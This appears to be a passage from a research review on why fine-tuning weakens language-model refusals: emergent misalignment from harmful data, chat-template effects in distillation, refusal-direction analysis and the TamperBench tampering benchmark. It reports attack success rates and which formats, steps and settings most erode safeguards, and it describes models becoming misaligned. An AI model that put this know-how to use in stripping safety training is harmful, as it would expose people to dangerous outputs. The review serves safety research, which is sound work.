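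Unlike code, reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. No model could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep 90% of the learning. The test sentences were the same as for code, so changing the training data was enough to turn an occasional late effect into an early one that affected every model. But medical advice also overlaps more with test sentences about safety and harm, and it is laid out differently from code, so this comparison does not separate the effect of content from the effect of how closely the training data matches the test sentences.

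Zhang and colleagues compared training loss with alignment scores on 320 harmful prompts across their financial-advice runs with different learning-rate schedules. The correlation was 0.84, so runs that learned the advice better, as measured by lower loss, tended to be more misaligned. With 24 test questions, some runs appeared to score 16 or 17 points higher on alignment than others despite having lower loss. With all 320 prompts, the largest such gap was about 2 points, which suggests that most of the apparent exceptions were noise.

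In both studies, misalignment depended on how much the model learned from the harmful data. Their results seem to conflict on whether a model can learn the task without becoming misaligned, but the studies measured learning differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tracked skill at writing insecure code, which levels off once the model has mastered it. Training loss can keep falling after that, as the model assigns higher probability to the exact wording of the training examples.

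The shape of the curve may also help to reconcile them. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose with the logarithm of the loss, roughly:

misalignment ≈ c − k log(loss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Each halving adds the same amount of misalignment, but the first accounts for two-thirds of the fall in loss. A model could therefore seem to have almost finished learning its task while much of the misalignment was still to come. This does not fully explain DeepSeek-V3.1, whose misalignment stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The test may also have missed small early effects, because it counted a checkpoint as safe whenever its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant.

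Zhang and colleagues found no schedule that gave much better behaviour at the same loss, but in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. Both results can be right, because a model can keep nearly the same skill without reaching the same loss. The data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used financial advice, which is closer to medical advice, where early stopping failed, than to code.

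Loss does not fully explain the results of either study. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on questions before the harmful fine-tuning to predict between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores across those questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. But models of different sizes also came from different families with different training data, so the correlations may reflect other differences, possibly including familiarity with instructions.

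### The reply from the format side

Those who emphasize format can accept nearly all of these findings. Most of the experiments used the same conversational layout for all training and testing, so they could not measure the layout's effect. The chemistry answers show that content matters when the layout is fixed, but not what would happen in a different layout.

Experiments that did vary format found substantial differences, including the average drop in misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote harmful data in another format. Lyu and colleagues found that matching templates raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 10 to 22 points. That is more than the 6-point average gap between similar and dissimilar safety data, though the models and tests were too different for an exact comparison.

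Some of the evidence about training length may depend on the test prompt. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also tested early-stopped models with system prompts that told them to be evil or malicious, or that mentioned insecure code. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. The early-stopped model had apparently learned much of the harmful behaviour even though it passed the ordinary test. In contrast, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time under the evil prompt, much closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

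Which factor matters more also depends on how much each one varies. Replacing good medical advice with dangerous advice changes the content drastically, while moving a question from one chat template to another changes the format only modestly. An experimenter who compared two similar sets of bad advice in very different layouts might well find that format had the larger effect.

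## Whether training in a model's own chat format weakens refusals more

To isolate the effect of layout, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small instruction-trained models on the same harmless questions and answers, once inside each model's chat template and once outside it. They then counted how many harmful requests the models answered.

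The familiarity hypothesis predicts that training in the chat template will change the model more, because instruction training has made it the most familiar format. The match account predicts the same when the test also uses the chat template, so only testing in both formats can distinguish the two. Another possibility, which neither covers, is that training in the chat template disturbs refusals in particular because refusal training used the same tokens.

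### Distillation on harmless answers

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training data give only one next token, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible token. If someone asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn and the training answer starts with bongos, the teacher may also assign tambourines a fairly high probability, so the student learns that both answers are reasonable.

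Budathoki and colleagues combined the two kinds of training:

loss = (1 − α) E[−log q(y | x)] + α E[log p(y′ | x) − log q(y′ | x)]

Here x is the request, y is the answer in the training data, and q is the student. The second average, called the forward KL divergence, runs over answers y′ weighted by the teacher's probabilities p. It is zero only when the student's predictions equal the teacher's. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. Setting α to 0 would give ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which they also ran for comparison.

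The students were the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the teachers were models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same families. Training used LoRA on 11,435 examples from Dolly, with eight passes in batches of 64, or about 1,430 steps.

The researchers' second format, which they call "non-chat" and describe as raw text, is still an instruction format. Their printed example has the standard Alpaca wording: a sentence that introduces the task, an "Instruction" heading, the request and a "Response" heading. The models had quite possibly seen this format before. The experiment therefore compares an instruction format that has the model's control tokens with one that lacks them, and does not test training without any instruction format.

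For the main results, every student took its safety tests in its chat template, as in normal use. One test was SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues also used. The other was HarmBench, which covers 320 harmful behaviours, each worded in five ways by another language model. These are the original attack success rates, in percent, and the changes after distillation, in percentage points:

| Model and test | Original rate | Change after Alpaca-format training | Change after chat-template training |
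|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | +0.64 | +4.14 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | +17.63 | +27.57 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | +3.14 | +35.32 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | +2.69 | +8.00 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | −1.36 | +4.70 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69 | +0.12 | +13.12 |

Training with the chat template weakened refusals more in all six comparisons, by 3.5 to 32.2 points, with a median of 8. Gemma's refusals weakened far more than the other models' on SORRY-Bench, but Llama's weakened the most on HarmBench.

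Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.63 points, to 29.81%, after Alpaca-format distillation with the forward KL divergence. This looks odd because other training methods barely changed the rate in the same format. It was 12.19% after supervised fine-tuning, 12.56% after distillation with the reverse KL divergence, and 12.50% with a mixture of both divergences. Reverse KL swaps the roles of p and q, and so penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL may have an unusual effect on this model, or the run may have been a fluke. If the usual figure is about 12.5%, the chat template's extra damage to Llama on HarmBench was closer to 27 points than to 10.

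The pattern also appeared in supervised fine-tuning without a teacher, where Qwen's HarmBench rate was 31.94% with the chat template and 17.75% with the Alpaca format. Results were similar for larger models. Gemma-2-9B's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 34.31 points with the chat template and 0.53 points without it, while Llama-3.1-8B's HarmBench rate rose by 7.00 points with the template and fell by 0.06 points without it.

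The small Gemma model is an exception on HarmBench, where it did worse after supervised fine-tuning with the Alpaca format (20.37%) than with the chat template (13.25%). The paper gives conflicting SORRY-Bench rates for Alpaca-format training, 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another, but both are far below the 53.18% after chat-template training.

### Why refusals might depend on chat tokens

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the models' refusals depend on the chat template's role markers and turn boundaries, and that training on harmless data containing the same tokens overwrites or weakens their connection to refusal.

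Training in a model's own chat format could plausibly weaken refusals more because of where the chat tokens appear. A model processes tokens in order, so only tokens that come after a request can carry information about it. The tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's come after the whole request and are the same in every conversation, so refusal training could easily tie the choice between answering and refusing to them. Fine-tuning on Dolly in the chat format then trains the model thousands of times to follow those same tokens with a helpful answer. In the Alpaca format, the "Response" heading takes their place, and the chat tokens never appear.

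Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found direct signs of such a dependence in six instruction-trained models, including the Llama and Gemma students. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. On the harmful requests, the models' attention tended to shift away from the request and towards the template tokens after it. The researchers then swapped internal values between the two requests in each pair and estimated the effect on compliance. Swapping values at the template tokens had a much larger effect than swapping values at the request.

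However, the values at those tokens already contain information from the request. The experiment therefore shows where the model combines that information, but doesn't establish that the particular markers matter. The model might combine it at any text placed between the request and the response.

Budathoki and colleagues' own tests give more direct evidence about the markers. When they left the role labels out of the HarmBench prompts, the attack success rate rose from 17.69% to 48.75% for the original Qwen model, from 12.18% to 22.31% for Llama and from 11.56% to 17.81% for Gemma. So all three models' refusals relied partly on the labels before distillation.

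If chat-template training mainly weakens the connection between those labels and refusing, its damage should shrink when the labels are missing. It did shrink in two of the models. Llama's excess over the original model fell from 27.57 points to 2.44, and Qwen's fell from 13.12 points to −3.00, but Gemma's stayed at about 8. Leaving out the markers for the beginning of the text and the end of a turn had a smaller effect, leaving 6 to 9 points of excess in every model.

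"Overwriting" may still be too strong a word, because fine-tuning may break the link between detecting harm and refusing without removing the detection. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses and trained a simple classifier on the activations there. In most models, it distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, the classifier still detected more than 99% of harmful responses in Gemma-2-9B. After fine-tuning on harmful text, it detected about 90%, and nearly 100% in Llama 2. The information about harm remained in the activations even though the models had largely stopped acting on it.

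### What happened to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also looked inside the students. At each layer they averaged the activations h over harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and over harmless prompts from Dolly, and computed the refusal direction:

r = (mean h on harmful prompts − mean h on harmless prompts) / ‖mean h on harmful prompts − mean h on harmless prompts‖

The division makes the length of r equal to 1, so only its direction counts. They then compared each distilled student's r with the original model's by cosine similarity. They also measured a projection gap, the difference between the average of h · r on harmful prompts and on harmless ones:

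| Model | Similarity after Alpaca-format training | Similarity after chat-template training | Projection gap: original | Gap after Alpaca-format training | Gap after chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.78 | 355.76 | 175.60 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.38 | 20.87 | 18.48 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.45 | 110.69 | 83.21 |

A similarity of 0.53 corresponds to a rotation of about 58 degrees, and 0.99 to about 8 degrees. Training in the chat template clearly changed how the students process chat prompts, but it is less clear that the change was in refusal.

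The harmless prompts came from the dataset used for training, and the researchers measured all activations in the chat template. The harmless half of the formula therefore uses the kind of input that a chat-trained student had just seen for 1,430 steps. If the student's activations on Dolly prompts moved a long way, r would turn even if its activations on harmful prompts stayed the same. A useful control would be to measure an unrelated direction, such as the one between requests for summaries and requests for lists. If that direction also turned by 58 degrees, the turn in r would be weak evidence of a change in refusals.

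The projection gap adds less information than it seems to, because substituting the formula for r shows that it is the distance between the two averages. It does not measure how widely individual prompts scatter around those averages, so a smaller gap does not necessarily make harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate.

The size of the turn also doesn't match how much refusals weaken. Llama's direction moved least under chat-template training, yet Llama had the largest rise on HarmBench. After Alpaca-format training, its direction barely moved and its gap grew slightly, but its HarmBench rate rose by 17.63 points (if that figure is correct).

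The researchers also ran a small causal test with 40 harmful prompts, each worth 2.5 points. Adding the original model's refusal direction to the activations of the Alpaca-trained students cut their attack success rates from 7.5–15% to 0–5%. Removing the chat-trained students' own refusal direction raised Gemma's rate from 25% to 62.5% and Qwen's from 20% to 55%. In those two models, the direction had rotated but was evidently still producing refusals. Llama's rate fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic, which the judge does not count as compliance. It would be more informative to add the original direction to the chat-trained students and see whether their lost refusals came back.

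### The teacher's template and the student's

In distillation the teacher reads the request as well, and it need not read it in the same format as the student. Budathoki and colleagues used this to ask which side causes the damage, training Llama and Gemma with all four combinations of format. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Model and test | Original | Neither uses chat template | Only teacher | Only student | Both |
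|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 26.36 | 28.33 | 30.86 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 11.44 | 13.44 | 39.75 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 16.90 | 18.33 | 51.36 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 12.50 | 12.75 | 19.56 |

The researchers conclude that the student's template is the main cause, because using the chat template only for the student raised every rate above the original, by 1.19 to 2.29 points, while using it only for the teacher changed the rates by less than a point. But a gap of at most two points between those two conditions is weak evidence for explaining damage as large as 35 points. Nearly all of that damage appeared only when both the student and the teacher used the chat template, as the researchers also point out.

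Using the chat template for the student alone lowered the rate in three of the four rows, compared with using it on neither side. Llama's HarmBench rate fell by more than 16 points, but that drop depends on the suspect figure of 29.81%. The rate also fell slightly in the two Gemma rows, which don't depend on that figure.

The supervised runs make the table harder to explain, because Gemma reached 53.18% on SORRY-Bench when trained in the chat template without a teacher. A teacher using the chat template therefore can't be necessary for the damage. Adding a teacher that received the request in the Alpaca format must somehow have limited the damage, bringing the rate down to 18.33%, even though half of the loss still came from the same Dolly answers in the same chat template.

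One possible reason is that the teachers had trained on Dolly-style answers. Their scores for matching reference answers were 30.44 for Llama and 31.51 for Gemma, well above the released models' 20.20 and 22.91, and one table lists them as fine-tuned teachers. A teacher fine-tuned in its chat template would imitate Dolly most closely in that template and might drift back towards its old style in another. The student would then receive two consistent signals when both teacher and student used the chat template, and conflicting signals otherwise. The students in the mixed runs may also simply have learned less. The table of combinations gives no scores for ordinary tasks, so it can't show whether they did.

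### Testing outside the chat template

Under chat testing the chat-trained students were worse every time, but familiarity and match both predict that. The researchers also tested the original models and the distilled students in the non-chat format. The first three columns below are attack success rates in that format, in percent. The last two, in percentage points, combine these results with the chat-format ones:

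| Model and test | Original | Alpaca-trained | Chat-trained | Effect of training template | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 35.15 | 50.61 | 54.39 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 35.44 | 33.31 | 42.56 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 19.92 | 40.99 | 71.51 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 17.75 | 34.81 | 27.56 | −1.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 44.92 | 57.65 | 54.09 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
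| Qwen, HarmBench | 33.94 | 38.44 | 38.56 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Here the chat-trained student is worse in four rows, one of them by only 0.12 points, and better in two. The match effect is the quantity calculated earlier from the results of Lyu and colleagues, who found more damage when training and testing shared a template. With H(A, B) again standing for the rate after training in A and testing in B, the effect of the training template is:

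effect of training template = ½ [H(chat, chat) + H(chat, Alpaca)] − ½ [H(Alpaca, chat) + H(Alpaca, Alpaca)]

The effect of the training template is how much worse the chat-trained student does on average across both test formats. It would be close to zero if only the match between training and test formats mattered, while the match effect would be close to zero if only the training template mattered.

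Neither the training template nor the match between training and test templates explains the results in every model. In Llama, the training template explains nearly all of the difference, since the chat-trained student is worse by about the same amount in both test formats. In Qwen, the match explains most of the SORRY-Bench result and about half of the HarmBench result. Gemma resembles Llama on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on HarmBench. Averaged over all six model-benchmark pairs, the effect of the training template is 8.6 points and the effect of the match is 3.1. Without Gemma's extreme SORRY-Bench result, the averages are 4.0 and 3.5.

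If familiarity matters, the training template should affect how much refusals weaken, but damage to refusals that depend on chat tokens could produce the same effect. A fairer test of familiarity compares each student with the original model, using the student's training format for both. On this test, the chat-trained students' rates rose by 15.5 points on average and the Alpaca-trained students' by 11.4. The chat template did more damage in three of the six rows, and the Alpaca format did more in the other three. If familiarity with the layout governed the damage, the chat template should have done more damage more consistently, unless the Alpaca format was nearly as familiar to the models.

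The same numbers weaken Budathoki and colleagues' suggestion to train outside the chat template and deploy inside it when safety is the main concern, an approach they warn needs more testing. Qwen trained this way looked slightly safer than before on SORRY-Bench in its chat template, but its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 12.73 points in the Alpaca format. A test in one format can miss damage that shows up in another, as with the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after harmful training. A company that controls the template its users' messages arrive in may accept that risk, but someone who releases the weights can't control which format people use.

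### Whether the chat-trained students simply learned more

The chat-trained students also improved more at the task than the Alpaca-trained ones. Budathoki and colleagues scored answers on four sets of ordinary requests by their overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L). With chat-template prompts at test time, Llama's average rose from 19.84 to 29.03 after chat-template training and to 24.75 after Alpaca-format training. Gemma's rose from 22.35 to 30.18 and 23.63, respectively, and Qwen's from 22.46 to 28.95 and 23.96.

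So Alpaca-format training had hardly changed how Gemma and Qwen answered ordinary chat requests, and it's not very surprising that it hardly changed their refusals there either. Training in the chat template might weaken refusals more only because more of the training takes effect in that format, much as it would with a higher learning rate.

The researchers reply with a comparison from Llama. The student distilled in the Alpaca format scored lower on ordinary requests than the model fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher (24.75 against 29.10), yet its HarmBench rate was higher (29.81% against 22.50%). They argue that if weak learning explained safety, the weaker learner should have been safer. But the two models differ in training method as well as format, and the comparison again depends on the suspect figure. With reverse KL, the Alpaca-format student scored 24.79 on ordinary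 requests and had a HarmBench rate of 12.56%, as expected if weak learning does explain safety.

Their experiment with mixed formats is a better reply. They put a share of the Dolly examples in the chat template and the rest in the Alpaca format:

| Share in chat template | Llama: ordinary score | Llama: HarmBench | Gemma: ordinary score | Gemma: SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.75 | 29.81% | 23.63 | 19.18% |
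| 50% | 28.62 | 23.06% | 29.60 | 38.94% |
| 80% | 28.74 | 24.50% | 30.24 | 44.39% |
| 100% | 29.03 | 39.75% | 30.18 | 51.36% |

Between 50% and 100%, scores on ordinary requests barely changed, while attack success rates rose by 12 to 17 points. Gemma scored slightly higher on ordinary requests at 80% than at 100%, and its attack success rate was 7 points lower, so task performance as measured here cannot explain the difference in safety. The score may level off before learning does, however, since a model can keep fitting Dolly's wording after its overlap with the reference answers stops improving.

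In the study's one result on learning speed, Llama's ordinary score and attack success rate both rose more sharply early in training with the chat template than with the Alpaca format. The weak form of the familiarity hypothesis predicts this, but the test was in the chat template, so better transfer would produce the same curves. To separate learning speed from damage to refusals, an experimenter could compare the refusals of the chat-trained student, at the step where its ordinary score first reached 24.75, with those of the finished Alpaca-trained student.

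### Harmful training data

These results cover only training on harmless answers with LoRA, in student models of 2 or 3 billion parameters. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models had only supervised training. Budathoki and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to show the same pattern, perhaps to a different degree, but did not test it.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, provide a comparison with harmful data. Their aim was to repair corrupted models, so they first had to produce some. They fine-tuned three instruction-trained models, again with LoRA, on a mixture of an ordinary task and 1,500 harmful examples. They did this in three formats: a minimal template, the model's own chat template, and a custom one. These are the attack success rates on 700 new harmful prompts, before and after training, when the test used the training format and the ordinary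 task was writing database queries:

| Model | Minimal template | Own chat template | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% → 61.9% | 1.7% → 62.1% | 0.9% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% → 61.0% | 9.3% → 61.6% | 11.6% → 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% → 62.1% | 2.4% → 63.3% | 49.9% → 63.1% |

All nine runs ended between 60% and 65%. The models must have been far more familiar with their own chat templates than with a custom one, so this result counts against the idea that familiarity raises the final level of harm. It doesn't show whether familiarity makes refusals weaken faster, because 1,500 harmful examples may have been enough to reach a ceiling in every format. Qwen and Gemma changed most from their starting levels in their own chat templates, but mainly because they refused more in those templates before training.

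Attack success was much lower when the training and test formats differed. Llama 2 trained in the minimal template and tested in its chat template had an attack success rate of 26.6%, compared with 62.1% after training in the chat template, so the mismatched training produced about two-fifths of the rise. This agrees with the results from harmless data. But without results for the opposite combination, training in the chat template and testing in the minimal one, the difference could be due to either the match between formats or some special vulnerability of the chat template.

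Refusals relearned in one format carried over only partly to another, as the harmful answers had. Guo and colleagues took the Llama 2 model that had learned harmful answers in its chat template and trained it to imitate the original model's responses to harmful prompts. With their largest repair dataset, training in the chat template lowered the rate of harmful answers in that template from 62.1% to 1.8%, while training in the minimal template lowered it only to 26.0%.

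## Whether base and instruction-trained models differ after harmful fine-tuning

Experiments that compare chat templates mostly use instruction-trained models, which have already been trained on many requests and responses, whatever the layout. Base models have usually been trained on far fewer. Giving both kinds of model the same harmful fine-tuning therefore seems like a natural test of the familiarity hypothesis, which predicts that the instruction-trained model will become harmful sooner unless its refusal training prevents this.

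TamperBench, the largest comparison of base and instruction-trained models after harmful fine-tuning, found opposite results in two model families. A smaller comparison by Betley and colleagues found that a base model was more affected than its instruction-trained version.

### How TamperBench compares models

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its refusals. Earlier studies of tampering used such different methods and measures that their results were hard to compare, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were base and instruction-trained versions of three Llama 3 models, four Qwen3 models and Mistral 7B. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

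They tampered with each model in nine ways. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representations at test time without changing its weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, they ran 40 trials with different training settings, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. They then measured each model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

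For each model, the researchers reported the highest StrongREJECT score among trials in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick models that comply with every request but are of little use to an attacker. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

### Opposite results for Qwen and Llama

After malicious tampering, the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.84 for its base version. It also scored lower under the most damaging kind of tampering, 0.85 compared with 0.89. The other three Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained models usually scored higher than their base versions.

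Those figures come from GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers against a written rubric. Hossain and colleagues also scored the answers with a small model trained to imitate the rubric's scores. It gave lower scores overall, so its figures should not be mixed with GPT-4o-mini's, but it found the same pattern. These are its average scores after malicious tampering:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained | Difference |
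|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

The direction of the difference is consistent within each family, but models in one family share much of their training data and methods. The table is therefore closer to two independent comparisons that disagree than to seven separate results.

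The gaps are also small in the largest models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average score between 0.82 and 0.85, with or without instruction training. This is consistent with the weak form of the familiarity hypothesis, which predicts small gaps in models trained long enough, but also with the content of the data and the training settings mattering most.

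### Willingness and answer quality

A model can have a low StrongREJECT score because it refuses or because it answers badly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the measure that way on purpose. Many earlier graders counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not explicitly refuse, even if the answer was useless. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an answer would help someone with a harmful goal, which depends on whether the model is both willing and able to help. For each answer:

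score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, the rubric's average score was within about 0.01 of the human average. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48.

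The combined score is a good measure of the danger a tampered model poses. It is less useful for finding out why a base model and an instruction-trained one differ, because instruction training affects both willingness and quality. Hossain and colleagues therefore published the parts separately. These are averages after malicious tampering:

| Model | Refusal rate | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) |
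|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 10% | 4.80 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 11% | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

Putting the Qwen3-4B averages into the formula gives 0.76 for the instruction-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, matching the published scores. If the instruction-trained model refused as rarely as the base model but its answers stayed the same, its score would be about 0.81. So refusals account for roughly three-fifths of the gap, and weaker answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the gap is much smaller and comes mostly from weaker answers.

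The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused equally often, so the instruction-trained model's slightly higher score came entirely from better answers. Hossain and colleagues explain the Llama results as a whole by saying that instruction training makes models better at following requests and that this improvement survives tampering.

This explanation fits the 1-billion-parameter pair less well, although that pair had the largest gap. The instruction-trained model gave more specific answers than the base model (4.71 against 4.33), but it also refused less often (12% against 20%). If the ratings for convincingness differed about as much as those for specificity, refusals and answer quality contributed about equally to the gap. The base model's higher refusal rate is odd, since only the instruction-trained model had refusal training, and the grader may have counted some failures to answer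 as refusals.

Answer quality can also make one base model look more resistant than another. With the GPT-4o-mini grader, the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) averaged 0.76 and the largest averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were 12% and 10%, so most of the difference in score came from the smaller model's poorer answers. This difference is as large as the one between Qwen3-4B and its base version.

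The same problem arises before any tampering. The instruction-trained Mistral 7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64, and its base version scored 0.31. Hossain and colleagues think the base model scored lower mainly because it was poor at following instructions. If so, the gap is weak evidence that instruction training made Mistral much less safe.

Which Mistral model was more susceptible also depends on the measure. The instruction-trained model's worst-case score rose by 0.26 to 0.90, while the base model's rose by at least 0.55 to at least 0.86. The base model was therefore more susceptible by the rise in score, but slightly less or equally susceptible by the final score.

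### Reading the answers by hand

To check the scores, Hossain and colleagues sorted ten responses to harmful requests from each of several models, before and after one kind of tampering. This table shows the number of each type before and after. "Answered" includes harmless replies and responses that continued the user's request before replying to it.

| Model | Answered | Only continued the request | Refused | Incoherent |
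|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, base | 0 → 8 | 9 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Llama 3 1B, instruction-trained | 8 → 8 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 3 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 7 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 5 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 5 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
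| Qwen3 4B, instruction-trained | 0 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 1 |

(The figures for the larger Llama base model add up to nine, presumably because one response was empty.)

The table suggests why the two families might differ. Before tampering, the Llama base models mostly continued the text of the request instead of answering it. The Qwen base model answered half of the requests and refused most of the others, which fits with the instruction text in its pretraining. Instruction training would then have taught Llama to answer requests, which the Qwen base model already often did, so for Qwen the main effect on these requests may have been more refusals.

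On this reading, familiarity with requests and responses raised the scores of the instruction-trained Llama models, and refusal training lowered those of the Qwen models. But ten responses per model are too few to establish this, and the counts fit poorly with the rubric scores. After tampering, the larger Llama base model still failed to reply in three of its nine recorded outputs, but its average specificity rating was 4.78 out of 5, almost the same as that of the instruction-trained model, which answered every time. The ten responses may have been unrepresentative, or the grader may have given high ratings to text that continued the prompt without replying to it.

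Differences in refusal training alone do not explain the pattern well. Hossain and colleagues describe the Llama models as having had substantial safety training, while the details for Qwen and Mistral are unknown. If refusal training reliably made models harder to corrupt, Llama should have benefited too, but the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused no more often after tampering than its base version did.

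Some safety training makes refusals more durable. A version of this Llama model trained with TAR, a defence that simulates tampering during safety training, still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering. But TAR had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%, so the model's lower StrongREJECT score was partly due to poorer ability.

### What a search for the worst case leaves out

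Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to measure how harmful a determined attacker could make a model, not how quickly. The 40 trials included training runs of 16 to 1,024 steps, so a model that reached a score of 0.85 after 20 steps would get the same result as one that needed 900. The search therefore cannot test the weak form of the familiarity hypothesis, which is about speed.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker form of tampering, limited to 64 steps and with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. This is closer to a test of learning speed, because a model that learns slowly has less time to catch up. The experiment compared defences, which reduced scores from 0.56 for the Llama 3 8B base model and from 0.39 for its instruction-trained version. If these starting scores are those of undefended models, brief tampering affected the base model more, even though it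 scored slightly lower than the instruction-trained model in the full search. Refusal training could explain this by giving the instruction-trained model more to unlearn, as in the earlier log-odds example.

The search also covered three chat templates, so a base model's worst result could come from one template and its instruction-trained version's worst result from another. This is realistic, since an attacker can also choose the template, but the comparison therefore doesn't show how the models respond to any particular format.

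The limit on lost accuracy can also make one model in a pair look more resistant. If harmful fine-tuning damages that model's general abilities more easily, the search is restricted to milder settings. This may have happened with Qwen. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% noticeably raised the scores of the instruction-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the two sizes with the largest gaps in the family. Under the looser limit, the instruction-trained models still tended to score lower than their base versions, so the limit explains at most part of the gap.

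Reporting the best of 40 trials also favours models whose results vary more. Suppose two models have the same average score across settings, but the standard deviation is 0.02 for one and 0.05 for the other. If the trials were independent and normally distributed, the best of 40 would be about 0.04 above the average for the first model and 0.11 above it for the second. This 0.07 difference is similar to many of the gaps between base and instruction-trained models. An attacker could exploit the extra variation, so it matters for risk, but it does not mean the second model usually learns harmful behaviour more readily.

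Even with the same template and number of steps, a released base model and its instruction-trained version would differ in three ways that affect the score. The instruction-trained model has more practice with the format and usually writes better answers, both of which tend to raise its score. It has also usually had refusal training, which tends to lower it, so the overall difference could go either way, as it did in TamperBench. Separating refusals from answer quality helps, but better answers could still come from familiarity with the format, greater general ability or both.

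### A base model trained on insecure code

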